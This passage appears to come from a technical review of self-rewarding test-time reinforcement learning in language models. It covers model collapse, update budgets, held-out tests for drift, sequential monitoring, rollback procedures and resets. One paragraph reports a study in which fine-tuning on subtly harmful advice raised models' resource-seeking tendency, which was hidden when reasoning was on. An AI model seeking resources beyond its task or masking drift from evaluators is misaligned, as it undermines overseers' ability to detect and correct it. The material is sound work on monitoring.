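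On MATH-500, all five of Wang and colleagues' models improved under TTRL with almost the same number of problems and steps as the DAPO run that collapsed, so 512 is not a general limit. These models started between 40% and 74%, which means many of their votes were right from the beginning. The fall on MMLU-Pro doesn't contradict the claim about small sets because that run used more than 1,000 problems and over 3,000 steps.

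Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as safe. He et al. considered their run on 32 wrongly labelled problems safe because accuracy on other benchmarks rose, whereas Wang et al. measured accuracy on the training problems. Training on a small set seems to preserve a model's general ability, but it doesn't prevent the model from getting the problems in that set wrong.

These aims require different budgets. Using fewer problems reduces the risk of a shared shortcut, but for a fixed number of updates, it means visiting each problem more often, which gives a wrong answer more time to become entrenched. In He and colleagues' single-problem runs, the leading answer reached at least 80% of responses after 20 updates. To keep minority answers available, training would have to stop well before the 600 visits per problem that left general ability intact.

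### How long a model lasts

Since models differ so much, an operator could measure how long a model can train before it collapses, then set its update budget. He et al. propose the Model Collapse Step, the point in a majority-vote training run at which fewer than 1% of the individual rewards match those the true answers would give.

They measured it for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. With eight rollouts and updates on one problem at a time, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. The measure was intended to predict these gains, and it did so at least as well as comparing a model's accuracy in one attempt with its accuracy in 256. It also needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers.

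The smaller model lasted longer in both pairs compared. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4B version, and a 3B model derived from Llama outlasted its 8B counterpart by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to wrong rewards. Two pairs are limited evidence, but they give no reason to allow a larger model more updates.

The Model Collapse Step is more useful for ranking models than for limiting the number of updates. Changing the settings moved the step a lot but left the ranking fairly stable, so a model that lasts 195 steps before collapsing in one setup may collapse sooner in another. Accuracy has also been falling for a while by the time 99% of rewards are wrong.

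He and colleagues say that the measure needs no true answers, but they define it by comparing each reward with the correct reward, which requires true answers. An operator without them could watch for near-total agreement instead, although a model that has learned to solve every problem would also show near-total agreement.

### Updating fewer parameters or tokens

A budget can also restrict which parts of the model change. *Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) added a vector of 3,584 numbers to the output of one component in each of a model's 28 layers. TTRL adjusted only these 100,352 numbers, called biases, and left the other 7.6 billion parameters frozen. Every run lasted 200 steps, and the reported scores come from step 200.

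They also tested another small set of parameters, an adapter based on a method called ReFT. It had exactly the same number of trainable values, but its change to each layer depended on the input. The table gives test-time accuracy on MATH-500 in percent, averaged over three runs.

| What TTRL updated | Parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Biases | 100,352 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
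| ReFT adapter, best step | 100,352 | 73.9 | 71.9 |
| ReFT adapter, final step | 100,352 | 67.0 | 61.6 |
| Whole model | 7.6 billion | 77.0 | 83.8 |

Updating the biases gave most of the benefit of updating the whole model. The gains also carried over to 4,500 other MATH problems, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.3% to 70.9% with no further training.

Training only a small number of parameters is not a safeguard on its own. The adapter improved at first and then deteriorated, and on a test of questions about diagrams it fell from a peak of 78.5% to 60.3%, below the untrained model's 73.6%. Vakada and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's structure and the absence of a KL penalty. Performance was more stable when only the biases were trained, but this was also true when the whole model was trained for the same 200 steps, so the experiment can't show that restricting updates to biases prevents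 collapse.

Biases also call for caution. A bias adds the same vector for every question, so a habit shared across questions could easily form there, and Ding suggests freezing output biases for this reason. One of Vakada and colleagues' models, trained on questions about images, developed such a habit. It answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph, and was right once. Before training, it had mostly replied that it couldn't tell. Its overall score still rose, so only a check of individual question types revealed the problem.

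SPINE, another variant of TTRL, limits which tokens the model trains on rather than which parameters change. It trains only on high-entropy tokens, where the model gives several possible next tokens substantial probability. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the ones before them, so excluding them from training should help preserve the model's wording. But the choice between two lines of reasoning often comes at a high-entropy token, and the majority vote still determines which choice earns the reward.

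### Choosing the problems

When the budget allows training on only some of the problems, *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) offers a way to rank them beforehand using the model's internal activations. The method first uses questions with known answers from a separate dataset to record how the activations differ between right and wrong answers. The model then writes one response to each test problem, and the problem's score is how closely the activations at the answer align with the direction associated with right answers.

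The method trains on the problems between the 25th and 60th percentiles, to exclude those the model can already solve and those on which its vote is probably wrong. On AIME, this leaves 11 of the 30 problems. The table gives average single-response accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, including the problems excluded from training.

| Problems used for TTRL | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
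| All | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| 35% at random | 55.1 | 41.4 |
| 35% chosen by SelectTTRL | 56.3 | 42.9 |

SelectTTRL did better than random selection in nine of 12 comparisons, but in ten of the 12 it did worse than training on every problem. It therefore mainly saves computation, with a modest loss of accuracy. These scores don't show whether a model trained on the selected problems would take longer to collapse.

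The signal that Li and colleagues use is fixed before training, like the weights in RESTRAIN, so the updates can't inflate it. A budget based on this signal would require scoring any new questions.

### A budget for a stream that never ends

With a fixed batch of problems, the operator can cap the total number of updates at the start. A service that learns from its users keeps receiving new questions, so a daily limit doesn't cap the total. At 100 steps a day, a model would take ten days to reach 1,000 steps, the point at which He and colleagues' most stable run failed.

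Seeing each question only once doesn't remove the danger. A run by He and colleagues on 16,384 problems collapsed even though it made little more than one pass through them. In Ding's theory, a stream of new questions is the worst case, because questions the model is still uncertain about keep arriving and a shared bias can keep growing. With a coupling of 0.1, questions that start at 62% and the step size used in the simulations, a small shared bias would double about every 180 steps, or every 5,800 questions. A real model's figures could be very different, but such growth would be hard to notice until shortly before it caused serious harm.

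Ding suggests dividing the problems into small chunks but has not tested this. The equations imply that the result would depend on when training on each chunk stops. With a coupling of 0.1 and no new sampling noise, a chunk of 100 problems multiplies a shared bias by about 1.7 if training stops when the leading answers reach 79%, but by only 0.74 if training continues until they reach 95%. Stopping early helps keep wrong answers from becoming entrenched, but it could let a shared bias grow from one chunk to the next.

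A KL budget, like a KL penalty, limits the total distance moved only if its reference stays fixed. Suppose each day's updates move the model 0.001 nats from the previous day's version, always in the same direction. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so after ten days the model is about 0.1 nats from the original, ten times the sum of the daily divergences.

The safest update budget for a service covers a single task, after which the system discards the updated copy. If the service is meant to keep what it learns, the budget can instead cap the total number of updates since the last version that passed a check on problems with known answers. At the cap, the operator either runs another check before allowing more updates or restores an earlier version. No experiment has yet established how high the cap can safely be for a language model in continuous use.

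## How can a small labelled test set reveal drift?

A self-rewarding loop can't measure its own error, because self-reward can be high whether or not the model's accuracy has collapsed. In ordinary training on the DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw self-reward jump towards its maximum as accuracy collapsed. When they trained on the easiest third of those problems, self-reward also rose quickly and settled at about 0.9, but held-out accuracy didn't fall during three passes through the data.

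Known answers can separate the two cases. The operator keeps a held-out set of labelled questions out of the updates, samples responses to them, and scores each response twice, once by majority vote and once against the true answer. The quantity to watch is

gap = average self-reward − average accuracy.

In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts answer 52, two give the correct answer, 46, and one answers 47. The self-reward averages 5/8 and accuracy is 2/8, so the gap is 3/8. With voting, the gap always equals the share of rollouts that are wrong but rewarded minus the share that are right but unrewarded.

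Most models have some gap between agreement and accuracy before training, so the gap's growth matters more than its size. If agreement rises from 60% to 90% while accuracy stays at 50%, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, and the model's confidence becomes a less reliable sign that its answers are right. If the gap grows while accuracy falls, the model may be starting to collapse.

A held-out set can only reveal changes that carry over to other questions. For example, the run by He and colleagues on 32 wrongly labelled problems raised accuracy on other benchmarks, so a held-out set would not have revealed the mistakes. To find them, someone has to check the answers to the live questions.

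### Stopping near the peak

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set they tried. Accuracy on the other sets was close to its best at the step chosen with the 174 problems.

This is good evidence that a small set can catch a large collapse in ordinary training. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of drift, because the test sets all consisted of competition maths and couldn't show a loss of translation ability or a change in refusals. The operator can also recognise the peak only after accuracy has started to fall, so they need saved versions to return to.

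### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that its makers could have asked. With one response to each of n questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the size of an AIME set, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends almost two standard errors each way, from about 32% to 68%. With 174 questions, the standard error is still 3.8 points.

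Detecting a change takes more questions because both measurements contain noise. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The fall then has to be about 2.49 standard errors of the difference. With independent samples, each measurement needs

2.49² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05²,

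or about 1,080 questions.

Sampling more responses per question reduces the variance of a score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so 64 responses to each of 30 questions give a less precise score than one response to each of 1,920 questions.

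Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Similarly, six rewordings each of 50 questions provide an amount of information closer to that of 50 independent questions than 300.

### Comparing the same questions before and after

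Asking both versions of the model the same questions removes much of the noise, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect damage from compressing a model. The method counts only the questions on which the result changed, and it works for any before-and-after comparison.

Suppose an operator tests 400 questions before and after an update.

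| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 240 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy has fallen from 70% to 65%. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 60 changed results would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of 40 or more losses would be 0.7%, so the fall is probably real. Treating the two scores as independent would put the chance of a fall this large at 6.5%, too high for an alarm at the 5% level.

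The next table shows how many questions each measurement needs for an 80% chance of detecting falls of different sizes. The paired figures assume that 5% of questions change from wrong to right.

| Fall from 70% to | Independent samples | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6,600 | 1,850 |
| 65% | 1,080 | 370 |
| 60% | 280 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 45 |

A few dozen questions can reveal a severe drop in accuracy, and a few hundred can reveal a moderate one. Pairing, which means testing the model on the same questions before and after learning, reduces the number of questions needed by an amount that depends on how many results change. Kübler and colleagues calculate that at 50% accuracy, with 10% of results changing, pairing reduces the variance of the difference to about a fifth of what it would be with separate question sets.

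Test results can change even when the model stays the same. In tests, rerunning an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 1.3% of the results, and using different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. The operator should therefore rerun the original model alongside the updated one instead of relying on an old score.

The test should also use the same sampling temperature as the live service. Miller warns that lowering it to reduce noise changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, and training then makes the right answer disappear from its samples. At temperature zero, the model would probably give the wrong answer both before and after training, so the operator wouldn't notice the change.

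A test that raises no alarm can still have missed a change. If 30 results had improved and 30 had worsened in the example, the measured change would be zero, but the 90% confidence interval would run from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 3.2. Reporting that range lets the operator see how large a decline the test could have missed.

### How repeated use wears out the set

Using accuracy on a held-out set to choose which updates to keep biases the chosen updates' scores upward, because some updates score well by luck. Measuring accuracy without using it for selection doesn't cause this bias. Suppose 20 candidate updates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the operator picks the one that scores best on 300 questions. If the errors in their scores are independent, the winner's score will be about 5 points too high on average. Choosing the next candidates based on earlier scores can add to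 this bias.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show that reusing a held-out set can inflate the accuracy measured on it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

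Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what each test reveals. It needs one labelled set that developers can consult freely and another that stays sealed. For each new version of the model:

1. A program measures accuracy on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it adds random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the accuracy on the open set, which reveals very little about the sealed one.
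4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the accuracy on the sealed set with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every reported accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of versions tested can grow exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the open set gives a badly wrong accuracy for only a limited number of them.

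The proof also holds for other estimates in place of the accuracy on the open set. An operator could use the self-reward on live questions, minus the gap at the start of training. The operator would then get a new figure from the sealed set only when the gap had changed by more than the threshold.

The guarantee requires an impractically large set. The published formula gives about 55 million sealed questions for 100 versions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough to prevent overfitting in their experiment. A set of a few hundred questions still has no proven guarantee.

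Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly test their models on the same hidden answers. It works as follows:

1. A program scores the new version on the held-out set.
2. If the score beats the best one reported so far by more than a set margin, the program reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
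3. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

Small lucky gains therefore give a developer no information to build on. With n questions and k versions, the error in the Ladder's reported best score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. An ordinary leaderboard can have an error proportional to √(k/n) if someone exploits it. Blum and Hardt tested this by combining random guesses that happened to score well on 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon reported results much better than the guesses' true performance, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

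A variant of the method needs no tuning because its margin is one standard error of the paired difference. The proof for the original method again requires a large test set. It would take about 280,000 questions to keep the measured accuracy of the best of 100 versions within 5 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

The Ladder never reports a decline, which is a more serious drawback for detecting drift. If accuracy falls from 72% to 40%, the program still reports 72%. It can help an operator decide which updates to keep, but it can't alert them to drift. A reversed version that reports only new lows would fix this.

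With a few hundred labelled questions, the practical choice is to keep two sets. Developers use one to choose between updates and test only occasional candidates on the other. They replace the second set once its results have influenced several decisions. It also stays reliable for longer if they report only a pass or fail from it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) bases a method on such yes-or-no answers.

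### What the set should contain

A useful test set needs questions like those in the live stream, tests of general abilities that the updates don't target, and requests that test safety behaviour. The safety part should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks.

The operator should score each part separately, as this invented example shows.

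| Part of the set | Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the live stream | 200 | 120 | 140 |
| General abilities | 100 | 80 | 78 |
| Safety behaviour | 100 | 95 | 82 |
| Whole set | 400 | 295 | 300 |

Overall accuracy has risen by about a point, while the model now fails 18 safety questions instead of five.

Kübler and colleagues propose a test for damage confined to one part of the test set. It finds the part where results have worsened most relative to noise, then simulates an unchanged model to see how often chance alone would produce a decline that large in at least one part. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and chance would produce a drop at least that large 21% of the time. Chance would produce a decline as large as the one in the worst part 1.4% of the time.

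Within each part, listing the questions whose results changed can reveal a pattern that the counts don't, such as failures on every question about dates. Lin and colleagues' counts of degraded and learned problems can also show changes that the average hides.

Safety tests also need a large sample to detect small shifts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured changes in behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. One test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure whether models sought more resources or influence than a task required. The smallest shift it could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

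Testing a model only with reasoning switched on can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored only 1.2 points lower on the resource-seeking questions than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. If a service lets users or operators change the reasoning setting, the safety test should cover both modes.

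### Leaks and ageing

A held-out question can leak into the updates even if its answer stays secret. A user may paste in a question from a public benchmark, or the service may learn from the operator's own test requests. The model then trains on its own votes for that question, so its score on the question no longer represents its accuracy on others. When Vakada and colleagues updated only biases, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 6 points more on the problems it adapted to than on others from the same source. If the whole held-out set leaked, the model's score on it could be too high by a similar amount.

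To prevent leaks, the operator can write new questions, turn off learning for test requests, and block updates on questions that closely match the held-out set. Blocking exact copies isn't enough, since users can reword a question.

The set also becomes outdated as facts change and users ask about new subjects. If the operator replaces a fifth of the questions each month, most of the set can still be compared with earlier months. The original model should also answer the new questions, so that the operator can tell whether a lower score comes from harder questions or a worse model.

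### When there is no answer key

For open-ended requests, people have to judge the responses. Yang and colleagues list independent audits as one way people can still guide a model that learns without regular human supervision. They also recommend evaluating the quality of the feedback separately from the model's abilities. For a self-rewarding model, this means checking whether the responses with the highest rewards are the best ones.

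One way to audit a live service is to draw a random sample of recent requests, have the original and current models respond to each, and show reviewers the paired responses without saying which model wrote which. If reviewers prefer the original's response in 60 of 100 pairs, the current model has probably become worse, since chance alone would produce a result of 60 or more only 2.8% of the time. Reviewers should also check factual claims, because the better-written response may contain the more serious mistake.

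An AI judge can cover more responses, but people need to check its labels. Kaplan's classifier matched reviewers' labels on 96% of the sampled replies that took a clear position. However, another AI labelled all 60 replies in that sample, and a person labelled only 20. Kaplan argues that a judge's fixed biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls in the judge's blind spots. Training can push a model into those blind spots, so each audit should include new responses that people have read.

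## When should a model be rolled back, and to what?

When a held-out test shows that a model has drifted, the operator can roll it back, which means replacing the current weights with an earlier saved version. The operator has to notice the drift early, pick a version saved before it began, and keep the next round of learning from repeating it.

### A working procedure

Suppose a service saves its model every 50 steps and an alarm goes off at step 1,000. A careful operator would respond in this order:

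1. **Stop learning.** Freezing the weights costs only some delayed learning, so even a weak signal justifies it.
2. **Confirm the problem.** Test the current and original versions on labelled questions, and resume learning if the current one passes.
3. **Find the last good version.** Accuracy may have started falling well before the alarm, so the version from step 950 could already be damaged.
4. **Restore the whole training state,** not just the weights.
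5. **Clear the queue** of responses and pseudo-labels that the damaged model produced.
6. **Fix the cause** before learning resumes.

If the model kept getting worse once the drift began, the search in step 3 needs at most five tests for the 20 saved versions. The operator can test the version from step 500, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. To save storage, the operator can keep the original and all recent versions and delete some of those in between.

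Step 4 matters because the Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients. If the operator restores only the weights, the first new updates continue partly in the old direction. The operator can avoid this by clearing the averages or restoring the ones saved with the good version. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the averages take about 64 GB at four bytes per number, compared with 16 GB for the weights at two bytes. An averaged teacher, a refreshed reference policy or a learned checker may also have drifted, so the operator has to restore those too.

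Queued questions can stay, but the restored model should vote on them again. It is safer to set aside questions that arrived around the time the drift began until someone reviews them, because a burst of spam or a sudden change of subject may have caused the drift.

### Signals that need no labels

Labelled tests are often too slow or expensive to run after every update, so an operator might use cheaper signals to decide when to run one. Much of the evidence about these signals comes from models that sort images into fixed classes and adapt while in use. Many adapt to noise, blur or bad weather in the images by adjusting a small share of their weights to make their predictions more confident.

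| Signal | When it moved | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate falls | Before accuracy fell, in language models at test time | It also falls when the right answer wins |
| KL divergence jumps | With the fall in accuracy, in ordinary language-model training | Useful learning also increases it |
| Self-reward nears its maximum | With the fall in accuracy, in ordinary language-model training | It also happens when a model settles harmlessly on a small set of questions |
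| Entropy becomes very low | After collapse, in image classifiers | A collapsed language model can produce high-entropy text |
| Responses shrink | Timing not established | A model may simply have stopped rambling |
| Fewer distinct answers across questions | With the rise in errors, in image classifiers | Sometimes only a few answers are correct |
| Gradients spike, then nearly vanish | As collapse began, in image classifiers | Their normal size differs between models |
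| Weights keep growing | Clearly only after collapse, in image classifiers | The warning comes too late |

In Shafayat and colleagues' long training run, KL divergence and self-reward jumped only as held-out accuracy began to collapse, so monitoring them would have detected the collapse but given little warning beforehand. Self-reward also approached its maximum in their test-time run on 30 AIME problems, which remained stable, so an alarm based on self-reward alone would have been false.

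Falling entropy is harder to interpret because a language model has more than one kind of entropy. After the long run collapsed, the entropy of its answers was close to zero, but the entropy of the text around them was very high. An alarm for falling token entropy would therefore have missed this collapse, one of the clearest on record.

Response length can also change for good or bad reasons. TTRL made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ramble less while its accuracy rose. But a model trained with a faulty judge stopped giving any reasoning. A sudden drop in length is a good reason to read some responses, but not to roll back automatically.

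The sizes of a model's gradients and weights are two further signals. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that an image classifier's gradients suddenly grew as it began to collapse, then shrank almost to zero. In a healthy run, the gradients stayed within a stable range. That range varies between models and types of image damage, so Niu and colleagues found no general threshold. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) saw weights grow throughout adaptation, but the growth became dramatic only after accuracy had collapsed.

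### Fewer distinct answers

Counting answers across different questions can help identify a model that gives the same answer to all of them. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the variety of image classifiers' predictions with the effective number of classes, which is e raised to the entropy of the average prediction over a recent window. If a model uses 100 classes equally often, the number is 100. In their experiments, it tended to fall as errors rose, gradually under mild drift and sharply during collapse.

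An operator could apply the same measure to a language model's final answers. Suppose 100 maths questions initially receive 100 different answers. If the model starts giving the answer 1 to half of the questions, the effective number of answers drops from 100 to about 14. If its repeated attempts at each question come to agree, but the answers still differ between questions, the number stays at 100. The measure can therefore distinguish a model that repeats one answer across questions from one that is converging normally, which agreement rates can't do. It would still miss a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question, and it is much less useful for yes-or-no questions.

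Amar and Lindenbaum also use the signal to prevent collapse. Their method, SCALAR, stores the latest 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that every class has roughly the same total weight. The classifier then trains on a mixture of the rescaled and original labels.

SCALAR was tested on streams in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. With fast adaptation, the standard method collapsed in two of three runs and averaged 86.8% error. With SCALAR, it never collapsed and averaged 48.1% error. With slow adaptation, SCALAR raised error slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%.

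Narrowing can also be the right response to the data. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared, a cautious version of another adaptation method, EATA, reduced its error to 44.2% by the fifth pass. With SCALAR added, the error was 48.7%, because SCALAR kept assigning weight to the 950 missing classes. For language models, forcing answers to be equally common would often be wrong. Even when balance is appropriate, forcing it may not help, since rewarding balanced answers didn't stop Ding's small Transformer from losing accuracy.

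### Checking often without constant false alarms

Testing a model more often produces more false alarms. Suppose an operator tests a model every hour and raises an alarm whenever a result that extreme would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. If the 24 daily tests are independent and the model hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% per test reduces the daily chance to about 5%, but the chance over a month is still more than 70%.

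A betting test can limit the total chance of a false alarm however long the service runs. It keeps a running score that behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the model has become worse. Suppose the operator will tolerate an error rate of up to 30%, and reviewers check randomly chosen live questions one at a time:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. A wrong answer multiplies it by 1.35, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.85.
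3. The operator raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

At a 30% error rate, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the operator checks it after every answer. If the error rate rises to 50%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 44 questions, compared with about 130 at a 40% error rate.

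The guarantee depends on fresh questions, because repeating the same held-out set makes each result partly predictable from the last. A long run of good results also slows detection. After 100 questions at a 20% error rate, the score would typically be about 0.001, and a jump to 50% errors would then take about 145 questions to detect instead of 44. Restarting the score every month fixes this, but each restart carries a new false alarm risk of up to 5%. That averages at most one false alarm every 20 months, which many operators would accept.

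### Monitoring without labels on live data

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a related test for image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled data. The test calculates a lower bound on the classifier's average error since adaptation began, which remains valid however often someone checks it. The test raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error by more than a set tolerance, which was 5 percentage points in most experiments. Schirmer and colleagues capped the total chance of a false alarm at 20%.

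The live images have no known labels, so the test estimates error from the classifier's uncertainty. It takes the share of live images with uncertainty above a threshold and subtracts the share of labelled calibration images that the original model was uncertain about but got right. If 45% of live images exceed the threshold and the calibration share is 10%, the estimated error is at least 35%, before any allowance for sampling noise. The test resets the threshold after each update using 1,000 labelled images, because adaptation can make the classifier more confident without making it more accurate.

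With severe image noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It did not go off on ordinary images. Schirmer and colleagues also made a classifier collapse by setting its learning rate too high, so that it gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off soon afterwards. The alarm failed for methods that update only the classifier's last layer until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure.

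The test can detect a failure late because it uses the average error since the start. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% for 1,000 steps and then gets everything wrong. Its average error takes another 67 steps to pass 25%. After 10,000 steps at 20%, it would take 667. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest allowing occasional false alarms to get faster warnings.

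The false-alarm guarantee also holds only if uncertainty continues to predict errors well enough, and checking that requires labels from the live stream. An earlier betting test by Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) looks for changes in entropy, but Schirmer and colleagues point out that entropy can change without performance getting worse. Both tests were designed for classifiers. An operator who has 1,000 labelled questions for a language model could measure its accuracy on them directly, so the uncertainty-based test would mainly help when live questions become harder than the labelled ones.

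### What resets achieve in image classifiers

A system can also reset its weights without waiting for proof of harm. Researchers have studied four main designs:

- **Random restoration.** Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, introduced CoTTA. After every update, each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value, so half the weights have been restored at least once after 69 updates.
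- **Loss-triggered recovery.** SAR, the method by Niu, Wu and colleagues, resets the adapted weights when a moving average of entropy becomes suspiciously low.
- **Periodic full resets.** RDumb, the method by Press and colleagues, restores the original model every 1,000 steps.
- **Adaptive partial resets.** Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compare how concentrated the current predictions are with their recent average. When concentration rises above that average, their method, ASR, resets the layers nearest the output. The larger the rise, the more layers it resets.

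CoTTA's random restoration reduced error from 17.4% to 16.2% on a stream of 15 types of image damage. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that recovery raised SAR's average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2% on streams with unbalanced classes, and from 55.7% to 56.4% when images arrived one at a time.

These gains came from fairly short tests. Press and colleagues built a much longer one, with 7.5 million images per run and types of damage that gradually blend into one another. All but one of the existing methods they tried eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. CoTTA was one of the methods that did worse, although their version restored only 0.1% of the weights at each step.

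The table shows the percent accuracy of several methods that Lim and colleagues ran on this longer test. ETA and ROID both adapt the model, and ROID also continually blends in some of the original weights.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA, never reset | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
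| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID, never reset | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Periodic resets rescued ETA but made ROID slightly worse on the easy and medium streams, where it was already stable. ASR did best on all three streams, though it also includes a penalty that helps the model recover important weights after a reset. In a smaller test on the hard stream, ROID with ASR scored 21.4%. Resetting on a fixed schedule lowered the score to 17.2%, and resetting every layer each time lowered it to 16.0%, so both the timing and the extent of the resets mattered.

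RDumb works because these classifiers adapt quickly. Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, then declined more slowly than it had improved. Average accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so the interval made little difference once it was long enough. However, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case.

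Lim and colleagues lowered ASR's threshold so that it reset more often while the model was adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. They argue that interrupting biased updates helps even before the model is in danger.

### Do these results carry over to language models?

Returning to known weights is also easy to apply in self-rewarding test-time learning. It takes especially few resources when updates change only a small set of added parameters, such as the biases that Vakada and colleagues add.

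The best reset timing for image classifiers probably doesn't carry over to language models. In ordinary training, Shafayat and colleagues' model took 400 to 600 steps to reach its peak, with 512 responses per step. Resetting it would discard far more work than resetting an image classifier, which learns from a single pass over 64 images per step. A reset might also come too late, since models trained by He and colleagues lasted anywhere from under 20 steps to about 1,000 before collapsing, depending on the settings.

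Partial resets are even less certain. ASR starts with the layers nearest the output because earlier research on classifiers found that wrong labels corrupt those layers first. But a language model that has learned a shortcut through reinforcement learning may have changed in every layer. Restoring only some layers would also create a combination of weights that nobody has tested, so restoring a saved version of the whole model is safer.

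Resets also solve a somewhat different problem in image classifiers, which usually perform the same task throughout while noise or weather changes the images. A language model in continuous use has to handle new subjects and facts as well, and a full reset would erase whatever it had learned about them.

### Discarding the weights after every task

The strictest policy is to reset the model after each task by deleting the adapted copy. This stops drift from accumulating across tasks, even without an alarm.

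In image classifiers, Niu, Wu and colleagues note that restoring the weights after every image or small batch prevents the model from building on earlier examples, which limits its results on long streams. Resetting less often can work well if it is clear when the type of data changes. In Wang, Fink and colleagues' tests, a simple adaptation method had an error rate of 18.6% when it reset at each new type of image damage and 20.7% when it never reset. But the resets required a signal each time the type changed, which a live camera system usually wouldn't have.

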